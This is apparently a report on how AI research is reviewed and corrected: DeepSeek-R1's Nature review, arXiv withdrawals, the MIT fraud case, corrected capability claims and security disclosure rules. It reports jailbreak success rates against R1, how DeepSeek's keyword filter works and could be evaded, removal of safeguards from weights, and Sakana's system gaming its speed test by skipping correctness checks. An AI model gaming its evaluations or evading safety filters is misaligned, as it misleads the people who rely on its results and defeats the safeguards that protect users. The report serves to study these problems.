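Suppose that ICLR accepted 50% of the early papers and 42% of their matches, and that 30% of the early papers and 24% of the matches became highly cited. The estimated effect would be 8 − 6 = 2 percentage points. Elazar and colleagues estimated the effect using nine definitions of "highly cited". The estimate was below 4 points for seven of them and not statistically significant for four. They found no significant evidence that the effect differed between famous and obscure authors, or between high- and low-ranked institutions.

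If posting early does attract citations, for example by letting authors claim an idea before their rivals, the subtraction removes too much and makes the effect look smaller than it is. Elazar and colleagues thought any such effect on citations was unlikely to be large enough to matter. If they are right, authors whom a conference required to wait would lose few acceptances. They would still lose visibility and a dated claim to the idea, which are the main reasons authors give for posting.

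### Rejecting a paper that is already public

If our group posts its paper in May and NeurIPS rejects it in September because the method is too dangerous, the arXiv version stays online. The group loses a publication and a chance to present its work. If it has violated the code of ethics, NeurIPS may also inform other conferences. The code also lets NeurIPS revoke an accepted paper's publication status, but that affects only the conference's own record.

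A rejection could still lead the group to withhold code or weights it had not yet released, and other groups might hesitate to post similar work if they valued the conference more than the preprint. The conference has more influence before anything is public. In 2021 some ethics reviewers recommended that authors restrict the distribution of their code or data, which helps only if others have not already copied the files.

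The conference could also warn readers, but current practice makes that unlikely. NeurIPS does not publicly label the papers that referees flag, and authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. An ethics reviewer might recognise a serious danger in a paper that thousands of people have read on arXiv, and none of those readers would hear about it. A public list of such papers would draw attention to dangerous work, but if the review stays secret, defenders learn nothing from it.

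In 2015 SIGCOMM, a conference on computer networks, published a study of internet censorship that had used the browsers of thousands of people without their knowledge. After long debate, the programme committee printed a statement at the top of the paper describing the ethical controversy. This suited a paper whose harm lay in how the researchers had done the work. For a paper describing a dangerous method, such a statement would have the same drawback as a public list, and people who had already downloaded the preprint would not see it.

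Submitting a paper to ICLR makes it public, so a rejection there would come after the method was already out, even if the author had never used arXiv. Elazar and colleagues could study the conference because it releases the outcomes for all submissions, including the rejected ones. NeurIPS gives authors whose papers are rejected two weeks to publish the manuscript, with their names, on the reviewing website if they choose.

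### DeepSeek-R1 at Nature

Journals usually have more time to review papers than conferences do, and Nature is among the most selective. Scientific American reported that DeepSeek's R1 was thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. DeepSeek submitted the paper to Nature on 14 February 2025, less than a month after releasing the weights and the preprint. Nature published it on 17 September, after eight referees reviewed it. By then people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. The number of users was probably smaller, since one person or company may download a model many times.

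The January preprint reported no safety tests. It described a training stage meant to make the model helpful and harmless, and mentioned that safety training had led R1 to refuse some questions in a Chinese factual quiz. The referees noticed that safety tests were missing, and DeepSeek added a safety section to the supplement of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature version of the paper. DeepSeek collected some of that section's scores in April 2025, two months after submitting the paper.

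For the main test, DeepSeek's staff divided harmful requests into 28 types, such as cybercrime, self-harm, racial discrimination and breaches of professional ethics. They wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each type and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They put these to R1 and several other models, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. A safe answer acknowledged the problem with the question and gave suitable cautions, which DeepSeek preferred to a bare refusal. In a sample, GPT-4o's labels matched those of human judges more than 95% of the time.

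The second test used jailbreak prompts, which are instructions written to make a model ignore its safeguards. DeepSeek assembled 2,232 of them and combined them at random with the original questions. It ran both tests on R1 alone and with an external filter. The filter first checks a user's message against a list of sensitive keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and a set of safety standards to another DeepSeek model, V3, and withdraws the answer if V3 finds a violation.

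| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreak prompts | Refusals, plain questions | Refusals, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 27.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 5.4% | 25.2% |
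| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 17.1% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 3.6% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 50.4% | 79.8% |

Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to about a quarter of the plain questions and to 85.9% of those with jailbreak prompts. With the filter, the unsafe share fell from 8.5% to 4.3% when DeepSeek added the jailbreak prompts, because the filter refused 87.3% of those requests. The wording of the jailbreaks may have made them easier to detect. Only about 8% of the requests with jailbreak prompts received an answer that the judge considered safe.

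The comparison with closed models such as o1 is somewhat unfair to R1, because their makers may run filters that outsiders cannot switch off. V3 and Qwen2.5 are fairer comparisons, since both have open weights and DeepSeek tested V3 with its filter turned off. Jailbreak prompts raised their rates of unsafe answers to 36.4% and 29.7%, compared with 85.9% for R1. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so the difference between those two probably comes from the later training. The recipe that made R1 good at reasoning, or some choice DeepSeek made along with it, seems to have left the model much easier to manipulate. That matters to anyone who copied the recipe in the spring of 2025, and the preprint contained no hint of it.

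DeepSeek also reported results on six public sets of safety questions. It took the scores for four from HELM, an independent testing platform, and ran the other two itself. R1 did worst on HarmBench, scoring 35 out of 100 without the filter and 89.3 with it (higher is safer). DeepSeek blamed the low score on requests for copyrighted material, such as the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song, which R1 supplied. In a separate test with 9,330 questions in 50 languages, R1's safety score was 74.2% without the filter and nearly 86% with it, close to the best model's 88.3%.

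### What the review changed

The referees obtained information that the public had lacked for eight months. DeepSeek disclosed an embarrassing number in a prestigious journal, advised developers who offer R1 as a service to add a filter, and printed its own filter's instructions for them to copy. But the filter is separate software, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it, and the review did not change the relevant figure for those users, which was 85.9%.

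Outsiders had found the weakness much earlier. On 3 February 2025, two weeks after R1's release and 11 days before DeepSeek submitted its paper, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI published *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025). *Illusory Safety* reported that R1 was somewhat less resistant to jailbreak prompts than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also reported that safeguards could be removed from a smaller model derived from R1, and from models that the three American companies let customers adapt. DeepSeek's safety section does not include a test of altered weights, although every downloaded copy of R1 carries this risk.

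The section also tests only whether R1 will respond to a harmful request. It does not test whether the response would help a criminal more than a search engine would, or whether R1 could carry out an attack on a computer network. Each type of harm has only 40 questions, half of them translations of the other half, so cybercrime gets as many as family ethics. A referee would have needed different experiments to judge whether releasing the weights was wise.

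The referees checked validity more thoroughly than safety. They questioned DeepSeek about the suspicion that it had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that R1 had not learned by copying those models' reasoning, though its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-written text. According to the supplement, those pages included a significant number of answers from OpenAI models. The AI researcher Huan Sun found the reply as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer and one of the referees, could not be completely sure, but thought other laboratories' replications made the accusation less likely to be true. The referees also got DeepSeek to describe the model in less human terms and to clarify what data it had used.

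Tunstall called the review "a very welcome precedent" and argued that without such openness it is hard to judge whether AI systems pose risks. In an accompanying editorial, Nature encouraged other AI companies to submit their models for review.

One critic, a researcher in AI governance, thought the review had been too lenient. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* explains the critic's commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence* on the R1 study. The critic objects that the main text has only one sentence on the training data, saying it came from the internet, and that even the 83-page supplement leaves out how DeepSeek collected the data or dealt with bias and copyright. The critic calls the safety tests thorough but static, because they use a fixed set of prompts while real attackers keep changing theirs. The paper also does not discuss who is responsible when the model produces something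 harmful.

The point about static tests has some merit, since Murphy and colleagues found that the models' robustness varied a lot between jailbreaks. But a fixed test that produces 85.9% unsafe answers is already a clear warning, and adaptive attackers could not raise that figure much further. Adaptive attackers could matter more for the filter, because its 4.3% figure is reassuring only if nobody learns to avoid its keywords. The commentary's recommendations include independent audits and ethics review by people from several disciplines. An audit would help most with the parts of the testing that DeepSeek designed and ran itself, and it could happen before a company releases the weights.

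### Attempts to build better review

Conferences could get better at referring papers to ethics reviewers without adding reviewers. Bengio and colleagues recommended an early automatic search for problem papers, so that a referral would no longer depend on one referee ticking a box. The search would find submissions that mention malware or a withdrawn dataset, but it would be less useful for a paper like the one on R1, which describes its method in ordinary machine learning terms.

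Language models might be able to read papers for meaning, which a keyword search cannot do. NeurIPS planned an experiment for 2026 to learn how help from a language model affects reviews in general. Each referee could use a model supplied by the conference on some papers and no model on others. The experiment did not require anyone to look for hazards, though a conference could easily add a question about misuse. NeurIPS forbids referees to put submissions into any other language model because authors submit their work in confidence, and that precaution would matter even more for a dangerous paper.

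The founders of a new journal for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, want to pay referees and publish their names. They think careful review is scarce because referees gain so little from it. Referees would write a short guide to each accepted paper, explaining who should read it, what it contributes and what to be cautious about. Software would suggest referees and flag errors that a machine can check. The founders hope eventually to publish papers within about a month of submission.

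A one-month review would remove much of the reason for posting a preprint first. An author who waited would lose weeks of visibility instead of half a year, and the referees could finish before the method was public. The guide could also include a warning about a hazard as part of the paper, which conference ethics reviewers rarely get to add.

The journal's founders, however, chose to start with foundational work, such as theories of how artificial agents behave and proofs that a system is safe, rather than with the papers that raise these problems, because conferences serve foundational work badly. They plan an ethics review only for "demonstrable, immediate harms", and think a scholarly journal should not be too confident about a paper's long-term effects. When a reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered money to make evaluations of their models' abilities more prestigious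 to publish, one founder replied that the risk of bias would make such funding more trouble than it was worth.

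## How quickly do readers find errors in preprints?

Outside researchers reported a weakness in R1's safeguards two weeks after its release, and the fuller tests that Nature's referees obtained appeared seven months later. If readers usually work as fast as those researchers did, they could catch most false claims about AI before anyone acts on them. arXiv's withdrawal records and a few cases with known dates give some idea of how quickly readers find errors.

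### Withdrawing a paper from arXiv

An author can delete an arXiv submission only until arXiv announces it, which on the usual timetable can leave as little as six hours. After that, the paper is a permanent part of the scholarly record, and arXiv will consider removing it only if the submitter had no legal right to license it.

An author can still withdraw a paper, as arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article* explains. The author selects the paper on their user page and writes a specific reason, which arXiv will publish. An author may not withdraw a paper because a journal has published it, since the listing can name the journal, or because a better draft is ready, since the author can post that as a replacement. Copyright complaints go through a separate procedure.

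arXiv then adds a new version of the paper, which has no link to the text. Readers who look the paper up land on this version and see a notice of the withdrawal, the reason and who made the request. The earlier versions remain in the submission history. Anyone who clicks on one can still download the full text, under a banner warning that the current version has been withdrawn. arXiv may also withdraw a paper itself if the paper breaks its policies.

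Withdrawing a dangerous paper therefore does almost nothing to contain it. Readers can still reach the method in two clicks, and an author who wrote "this would help people attack hospitals" in the public comments would draw attention to it.

Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) studied these comments in *WithdrarXiv*, a dataset of more than 14,000 papers that authors or administrators had withdrawn by September 2024. They grouped similar comments by computer, then read through the groups and defined ten categories of reasons for withdrawal. They then had the language model GPT-4 assign every comment to a category. On 1,620 comments that they had labelled by hand, its choices received an average score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

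Critical errors of fact or method led to 6,018 withdrawals, about 40%. Another 3,143 papers were incomplete, and 2,843 had been incorporated into another publication. Plagiarism (136) and violations of arXiv's policies (134) were rare. No category covers papers withdrawn because they were dangerous. The closest categories are administrative or legal problems, such as a dataset that had failed an ethics review, and policy violations, such as a personal attack on someone. A few authors with safety worries may have given a vague reason or none, but if this were at all common, a cluster of such withdrawals would probably have turned up.

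Rao and colleagues found that authors withdraw AI papers less often than mathematics papers. The withdrawal rate was 1.3% in machine learning and 1.5% in computer vision, against 4.7% in combinatorics and 8.0% in differential geometry. If the reasons for withdrawal in machine learning resemble those elsewhere, as the study suggests, authors have withdrawn roughly one machine-learning paper in 200 because of an error. The low rate probably reflects reluctance to withdraw papers more than it reflects their accuracy. An error in a proof can leave a mathematician with no theorem, whereas a machine-learning author who made an unfair comparison can still claim that the method works somewhat.

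### The MIT study of AI in materials research

One withdrawal is unusually well documented. Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, described an experiment in which a large, unnamed American company had supposedly given 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for inventing materials, in random order. The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and that patent filings rose by 39%. It also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, that the tool automated 57% of the work of generating ideas, and that 82% of the scientists became less satisfied with their jobs.

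Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Two prominent economists there, David Autor and the recent Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, praised the study. The paper was circulating widely by November 2024, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) reprinted its abstract, and it appeared on arXiv in December. The Wall Street Journal ran a favourable article on 29 December, according to the blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

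The first serious doubt reached Acemoglu and Autor a week later, on 5 January 2025, when Charles Elkan emailed them to question the paper's academic integrity. Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, thought the tool sounded too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it, according to *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report by Dugan and Lahart. He could think of only two American materials companies with so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and expected any company with such a valuable tool to boast about it.

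The public heard nothing of this for 131 days, and the study kept spreading. On 10 January *Will AI help or hurt workers?* (Daniel, 2025) promoted it on the website of one of MIT's schools. On 31 January Corning complained to a United Nations agency about the web address corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. In February Autor and Acemoglu took the matter to MIT's Committee on Discipline. Toner-Rodgers presented the study at an online workshop for materials researchers on 5 March. On 27 March the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, published a report that cited it. The European Central Bank also relied on it, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

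On 16 May, MIT said publicly in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT understood that only authors could request a withdrawal from arXiv, and it had told the author to withdraw the paper. The author had not done so, so MIT wrote to arXiv itself. arXiv's administrators withdrew the paper on 20 May.

Student privacy law prevented MIT from disclosing its review's findings. Dugan and Lahart conclude that Toner-Rodgers appears to have invented the whole study. 3M and Corning each told them that it had run no such experiment. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that the data were real and only the agreement to use them was fake.

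Referees might well have let the paper through. According to *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post by a materials scientist on the blog The BS Detector, Toner-Rodgers's website reported that *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading journal, had already invited a revised version. The blogger thought economists would have missed the worst warning signs, which were in the materials science. For example, the paper scored the novelty of metals, polymers and other materials on a single scale, though their structures are too different to compare that way. Almost every result was also suspiciously clean.

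Some clues could be found without any knowledge of materials. One appendix table marks an estimate of 0.195, with a standard error of 0.105, as significant at the 1% level, but their ratio of 1.86 gives a p-value of about 6%. A referee who pointed this out would probably have received a corrected table and an apology, but correcting the table would not have made the data real. Other clues could be found only by people who had seen earlier drafts. Dugan and Lahart compared two drafts and found that the reported number of research teams in the company had fallen from 421 in April 2024 to 221 in September.

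Elkan's email is good evidence for open publication, because a stranger from another discipline spotted what the paper's admirers had missed. But the email was private, so readers of the arXiv page had no way to learn of the warning. The materials scientist suggests that public comments on arXiv would have ended the affair much sooner. That is probably true of the technical criticisms, but a university would still have good reason to investigate an accusation of fraud before naming a student.

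### Three capability claims that readers corrected

Critics of a capability claim can often test the system itself, without accusing anyone of dishonesty. Readers corrected several well-known claims this way in 2025.

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's chips. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported the company's claim that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, and up to five times faster than existing kernels. The system generated many versions of each program, kept the fast ones and combined them. This kind of search will also keep a program that only appears fast because it exploits a flaw in how speed is measured.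 Before publication, Sakana had found the system doing this by reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run, and had discarded the affected results.

Sakana had missed other ways its system cheated. Outsiders who examined the kernels could not reproduce the speeds, and by 24 February Sakana had apologised. It explained that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which in a number of cases let it skip the check for correct answers. Outsiders could find this so quickly because Sakana had released more than 17,000 of the kernels. Also on 24 February, the newsletter Import AI (2025) described the speedups and the cheating in one item.

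Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), introduced a stricter benchmark and gave examples of kernels with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Researchers still use the original archive, but with precautions. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) takes the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems, rejects it if it games the test, and moves on to the next fastest.

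Errors in explaining a result take longer to find. In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore, released *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, about a model with only 27 million parameters. They reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, and beat much larger models. They credited its design, in which one module plans slowly and another works out details quickly, roughly as they believed the brain does.

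ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published its check on 15 August in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The check appeared seven to ten weeks after the paper, which ARC Prize says was released on 8 June but whose arXiv number suggests late June. By 15 August, posts about the model on X had received more than four million views, and YouTube videos about it more than 475,000.

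ARC Prize first ran the model on 100 hidden puzzles, on which it scored 32%. That was a larger drop from 41% than usual, but still within normal variation, and the team considered it impressive for such a small model. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 the model scored 2%. The team then changed one part of the system at a time to see which parts mattered:

| Change to the system | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
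|---|---|
| Replace the two-part design with a standard model of the same size | Within about 5 points of the original |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of not at all | Up 13 points |
| Allow eight rounds instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the examples that come with the 400 test puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |

The design that gave the paper its title therefore contributed little. Most of the score came from repeated revision and from training on the worked examples of the test puzzles. The model identified each puzzle by a label it had learned in training, so it could not attempt a new puzzle without being trained on it. Later researchers accepted the correction and built on the rest of the method. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treats the two-part design as inessential and reports changes that raised the model's accuracy on very hard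 Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%.

The third claim went in the opposite direction. On 7 June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple posted *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which they tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles but failed once the puzzles grew large enough, which the paper called a "complete accuracy collapse". Within days, newspapers around the world reported that AI reasoning had hit a wall.

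*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply dated 10 June that Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's model Claude Opus, made two main criticisms. First, Apple had asked models to list every move for the tower puzzle, and the list could exceed the maximum length of a model's answer. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take at least 32,767. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would produce the moves, models did well in a preliminary test. Second, some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat, had no solution. With a boat for three, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs, and Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to solve it.

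The reply had flaws too, and Lawsen later described it as a joke that had got out of hand. Neither criticism accounts for all of Apple's results. One model solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. Apple's evidence for a general collapse was weak, but its evidence that the models of early 2025 were erratic mostly held up.

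| Claim | Made public | Challenged | Gap | Fault | Spread before the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's kernels | 20 February 2025 | By 24 February | 4 days at most | The system cheated on the speed test | Technology press |
| *The Illusion of Thinking* | 7 June 2025 | 10 June | 3 days | Unsolvable puzzles and answers too long to give | International press |
| *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* | June 2025 | 15 August | 7 to 10 weeks | Wrong explanation of a roughly accurate score | Over 4 million views on X |
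| MIT materials study | November 2024 | 5 January 2025 in private, 16 May in public | Up to 2 months, then 4 more | No trustworthy data | National press, Congress, a central bank |

Four cases are too few to establish a typical lag, but they suggest why some errors last longer than others. Anyone with a suitable chip could run Sakana's code, and checking the river-crossing puzzle took only pencil and paper. ARC Prize's check required staff time and hidden puzzles that nobody else had, though the 100-puzzle run itself cost only $148.50. The data in the MIT study were supposedly confidential, so outsiders could not rerun the analysis.

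### How wrong results affect safety work

An overstated result can lead safety researchers to prepare for the wrong thing. If a 27-million-parameter model with 1,000 training examples really had reasoned better than the largest models, controls on advanced chips would be nearly useless, and a researcher who believed the claim in July 2025 might reasonably have stopped working on them. AI that used faster kernels to make other AI programs run 10 to 100 times faster would make AI research itself cheaper and quicker.

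The MIT study reached people who work on AI risk. According to *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, a forum post whose author had also believed the findings, 80,000 Hours cited the study in its case that artificial general intelligence might arrive by 2030. 80,000 Hours is a careers advice non-profit, and many of its readers choose jobs in AI safety. One false study probably changed that argument very little, but Acemoglu and Autor said they spoke publicly because of the paper's effect on projections about AI and science.

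Results that understate AI capabilities give false reassurance. An official who read in June 2025 that reasoning models collapse on hard problems might have concluded that they could not plan a long cyberattack, and put off spending on defences. Money spent on a false alarm sometimes buys protection that is useful later, but nobody can recover the months lost to false reassurance. Evaluators could also easily repeat the error in Apple's test when they test for dangerous abilities. If a limit on answer length stops a model halfway through writing an attack program, they may record that it cannot write one.

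Readers are probably worse at catching errors that make a model look too safe. Thousands of people can test a model on the Tower of Hanoi at home, and enthusiasts and AI companies have reason to show that models are better than critics think. Few people have both the skill and the permission to check whether a model can help make a pathogen, and the company that built the model has little reason to point out such an error.

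A quick correction may also go too far. Somebody who read only Lawsen's reply would have thought that Apple's experiments showed nothing, which was also wrong. Three days was enough time for a rebuttal, but not for anyone to respond to it.

### Papers that few people check

All four claims were famous, and it was fame that brought the people who checked them. Miura and Sakata (2025), in *From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite*, measured how unevenly preprints share attention. They counted each paper's citations over five years and calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

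G = (sum of |cᵢ − cⱼ| over all pairs i, j) / (2N² × mean citations),

where cᵢ is the number of citations to paper i and N is the number of papers. G is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations, and close to 1 if one paper has them all. For ten papers of which one has 100 citations and the rest have none, the sum is 1,800 and the mean is 10, so G = 1,800 / 2,000 = 0.9.

Across all the preprints in the study, G was 0.88. That is about as unequal as if 12% of the papers shared the citations equally and the other 88% had none. Miura and Sakata then matched each preprint category with the ten journals most like it in field, age and average citations. In every category, including computer science, citations were more unequal among the preprints than in the matched journals.

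Miura and Sakata tested two explanations. The first was that popular papers may attract citations because they are already popular, but this effect was no stronger among preprints than among journal articles. The second was the authors' reputation, which mattered more. Researchers who were highly cited in journals had an even larger advantage over their colleagues when they posted preprints. Miura and Sakata suggest that readers who cannot tell whether an unrefereed paper is sound rely on who wrote it.

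The comparison has weaknesses. The computer science category contained 116,555 preprints, while its matched journals averaged 1,348 papers, and readers will naturally ignore most papers in a pool that large. The study also left out attention from conferences and social media, which is a serious gap for AI.

Even so, errors last much longer in papers with few readers. If each careful reader has a 2% chance of noticing a certain error, as in an earlier example, it takes 50 readers on average to find it. A paper with 100 careful readers a day reaches that number in half a day, while a paper with one a month needs about four years. The gaps in the table above come from heavily read papers, and only from errors that somebody eventually found.

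The problem is even worse when an unknown group publishes a dangerous method. Defenders may overlook it for years, while an attacker searching for that method needs to find it only once.

### Citations to retracted work

People sometimes keep relying on an error after it has been found. The evidence comes from journals, where a retraction is the equivalent of withdrawing a preprint. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, randomly sampled 400 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 of them in a citation database. Of these, 212 (53%) had been cited by work published a year or more after the retraction.

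That figure is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the median paper had only one such citation and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. Some citing authors may also have been criticising the retracted work, or may have finished writing before the retraction. Gracia used an AI model to read and confirm 24 of these citations. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. The AI reading had failed the study's own accuracy check, so the 24 citations are examples and can't be used to estimate a rate.

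Retraction reduces citations. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 biomedical papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with similar papers from the same journals and years. The retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the similar papers before retraction, 0.66 times as many in the first year after it, and 0.47 times as many in the second year, when they still averaged about two citations each.

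Nobody appears to have made the same measurement for withdrawn preprints, and the effect could be larger or smaller than for retracted articles. arXiv puts its withdrawal notice on the page readers see first and removes the link to the text from that page. But publishers and databases have spent years building lists of retracted articles that editors can check against, and they pay less attention to withdrawn preprints. An author who copies a reference from someone else's paper will see neither a retraction notice nor a withdrawal notice.

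Language models worsen the problem, because developers train them on collections of scientific papers. Gracia estimated that one public collection contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that in 79% of cases nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Labels on retracted papers might help a good deal. In a related test, Gracia showed five models the original and corrected wording of passages from European law and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected wording 53% of the time, little better than chance. When each passage carried its date and a note identifying the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. arXiv's withdrawal notice is a similar label, but it appears on the web page, so a PDF downloaded before the withdrawal lacks it.

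## What computer security's disclosure rules offer AI research

Withdrawing a paper does little to contain a dangerous method, so anyone who wants to limit the harm has to act before publication. Computer security researchers often face this problem, because criminals can use an accurate report of a software flaw. Many practise coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix the flaw and publish the details after an agreed delay.

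### How coordinated disclosure works

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw, a common deadline in the field. The team sends the maker a report describing the flaw in technical detail. Until November 2026, each report included a notice, quoted by Google Project Zero (2019), of when the team would publish it. If the maker released a fix within 90 days, Project Zero would publish the report 30 days after the fix, to give users time to install it. Otherwise, it would publish on day 90.

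Without a deadline, a vendor could put off the repair indefinitely, because repairs cost money and customers can't complain about a flaw they have never heard of. Meanwhile, someone else may find the same flaw and use it. The deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry. If the vendor still misses it, its users share the consequences, because attackers can learn from the publication about a flaw that still works.

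Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, lists Project Zero's few current exceptions. The vendor can ask for earlier publication, the team may publish details that others have already made public, and flaws that attackers are already using fall under a separate Google policy. The team has rarely made other exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in processor chips. Anthropic, whose models now find flaws in other people's software, allows seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. It negotiates a timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure systems. If a vendor does not reply, Anthropic passes the report to an outside coordinator.

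Both organisations shortened their deadlines in November 2026 because of AI. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and attackers have the same kind of tools. Silvanovich also thinks that attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so the extra 30 days after a fix protect nobody. Project Zero has therefore dropped them. It will publish a fixed number of days after its report, whether or not the vendor has repaired the flaw, and that number will fall in stages:

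| When the vendor releases a fix | Old policy | From November 2026 | From February 2027 | From January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Published on day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 80 | Day 110 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

A vendor that needs 80 days to fix a flaw is still safe today, but from 2028 attackers will be able to read about the flaw for 50 days before the fix. Project Zero is moving in stages because vendors warned that a sudden change would expose users. Vendors also feared that they would fix flaws with strict deadlines before more serious ones, and that some companies would give up on a deadline they thought impossible.

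Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens vendors' deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic reports that different finders increasingly discover the same flaw, so a flaw is unlikely to stay private for 90 days. Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a fix before publishing the full details. Project Zero, by contrast, gives every flaw the same deadline, reasoning that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

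The earlier formula for expected lead time supports shorter embargoes when others are likely to find the same flaw soon. If someone else would find it after one month on average, cutting the embargo from three months to one reduces the expected lead time from 0.95 months to 0.63, or by about ten days. If others would need two years on average, the same cut reduces it by nearly two months. A shorter embargo therefore loses little lead time on flaws that any good model can find, but more on the rare flaw that nobody else is likely to notice.

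Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of sending it. Willis (2025) introduced this as a trial because a chip maker's fix doesn't reach users until companies such as phone makers build it into their products, and those companies may not know it is coming. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists only the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline. One entry, for example, records a report to Apple about part of macOS on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. Such a notice reveals little, since people already assume that a large program has undiscovered flaws. A similar notice about an AI method could be an idea hazard.

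### What security conferences ask of authors

Security conferences back coordinated disclosure with rules. Authors who submit to the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the four leading conferences, must complete a field on ethics. If they have found a flaw in a system that people use, the symposium strongly recommends telling the vendor before submission and requires it by the deadline for answering referees' questions, unless the programme chairs grant an exception. Referees can reject a paper partly or wholly for failure to disclose. Authors who describe a new kind of attack should discuss how people could use it for harm. A research ethics committee checks the papers that referees flag and may suggest that the chairs reject them.

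NeurIPS also expects researchers to follow a system owner's disclosure procedure, but the symposium sets a disclosure deadline before the decision on the paper. In each accepted paper, the symposium prints a statement of up to 500 words from the programme committee, giving its reasons for acceptance and any remaining concerns. An AI conference could use such a statement to warn about a hazard.

The USENIX Security Symposium has a rule that AI conferences could copy more easily. Under USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), authors submit their code and data to the referees in confidence wherever they can, and must make them public on acceptance. They may withhold from the public any material that would create "adversarial risk" if they explain the omission. The referees can then check whether our hypothetical group's model really finds software holes, without the code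 reaching criminals. The group still makes the first judgement about what counts as risky.

USENIX's ethics rules have changed from year to year. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, reports that USENIX first made an ethics section compulsory for 2025 and rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mostly because the section was missing. The 2026 rules required authors to attest that their plans for after publication were ethical, and USENIX could reject papers that broke the rules without review. For 2027 USENIX only strongly encourages the section, though it can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. Several of the 20 security researchers interviewed for the study warned that too many rules encourage mere compliance, such as asking a language model to write the ethics section.

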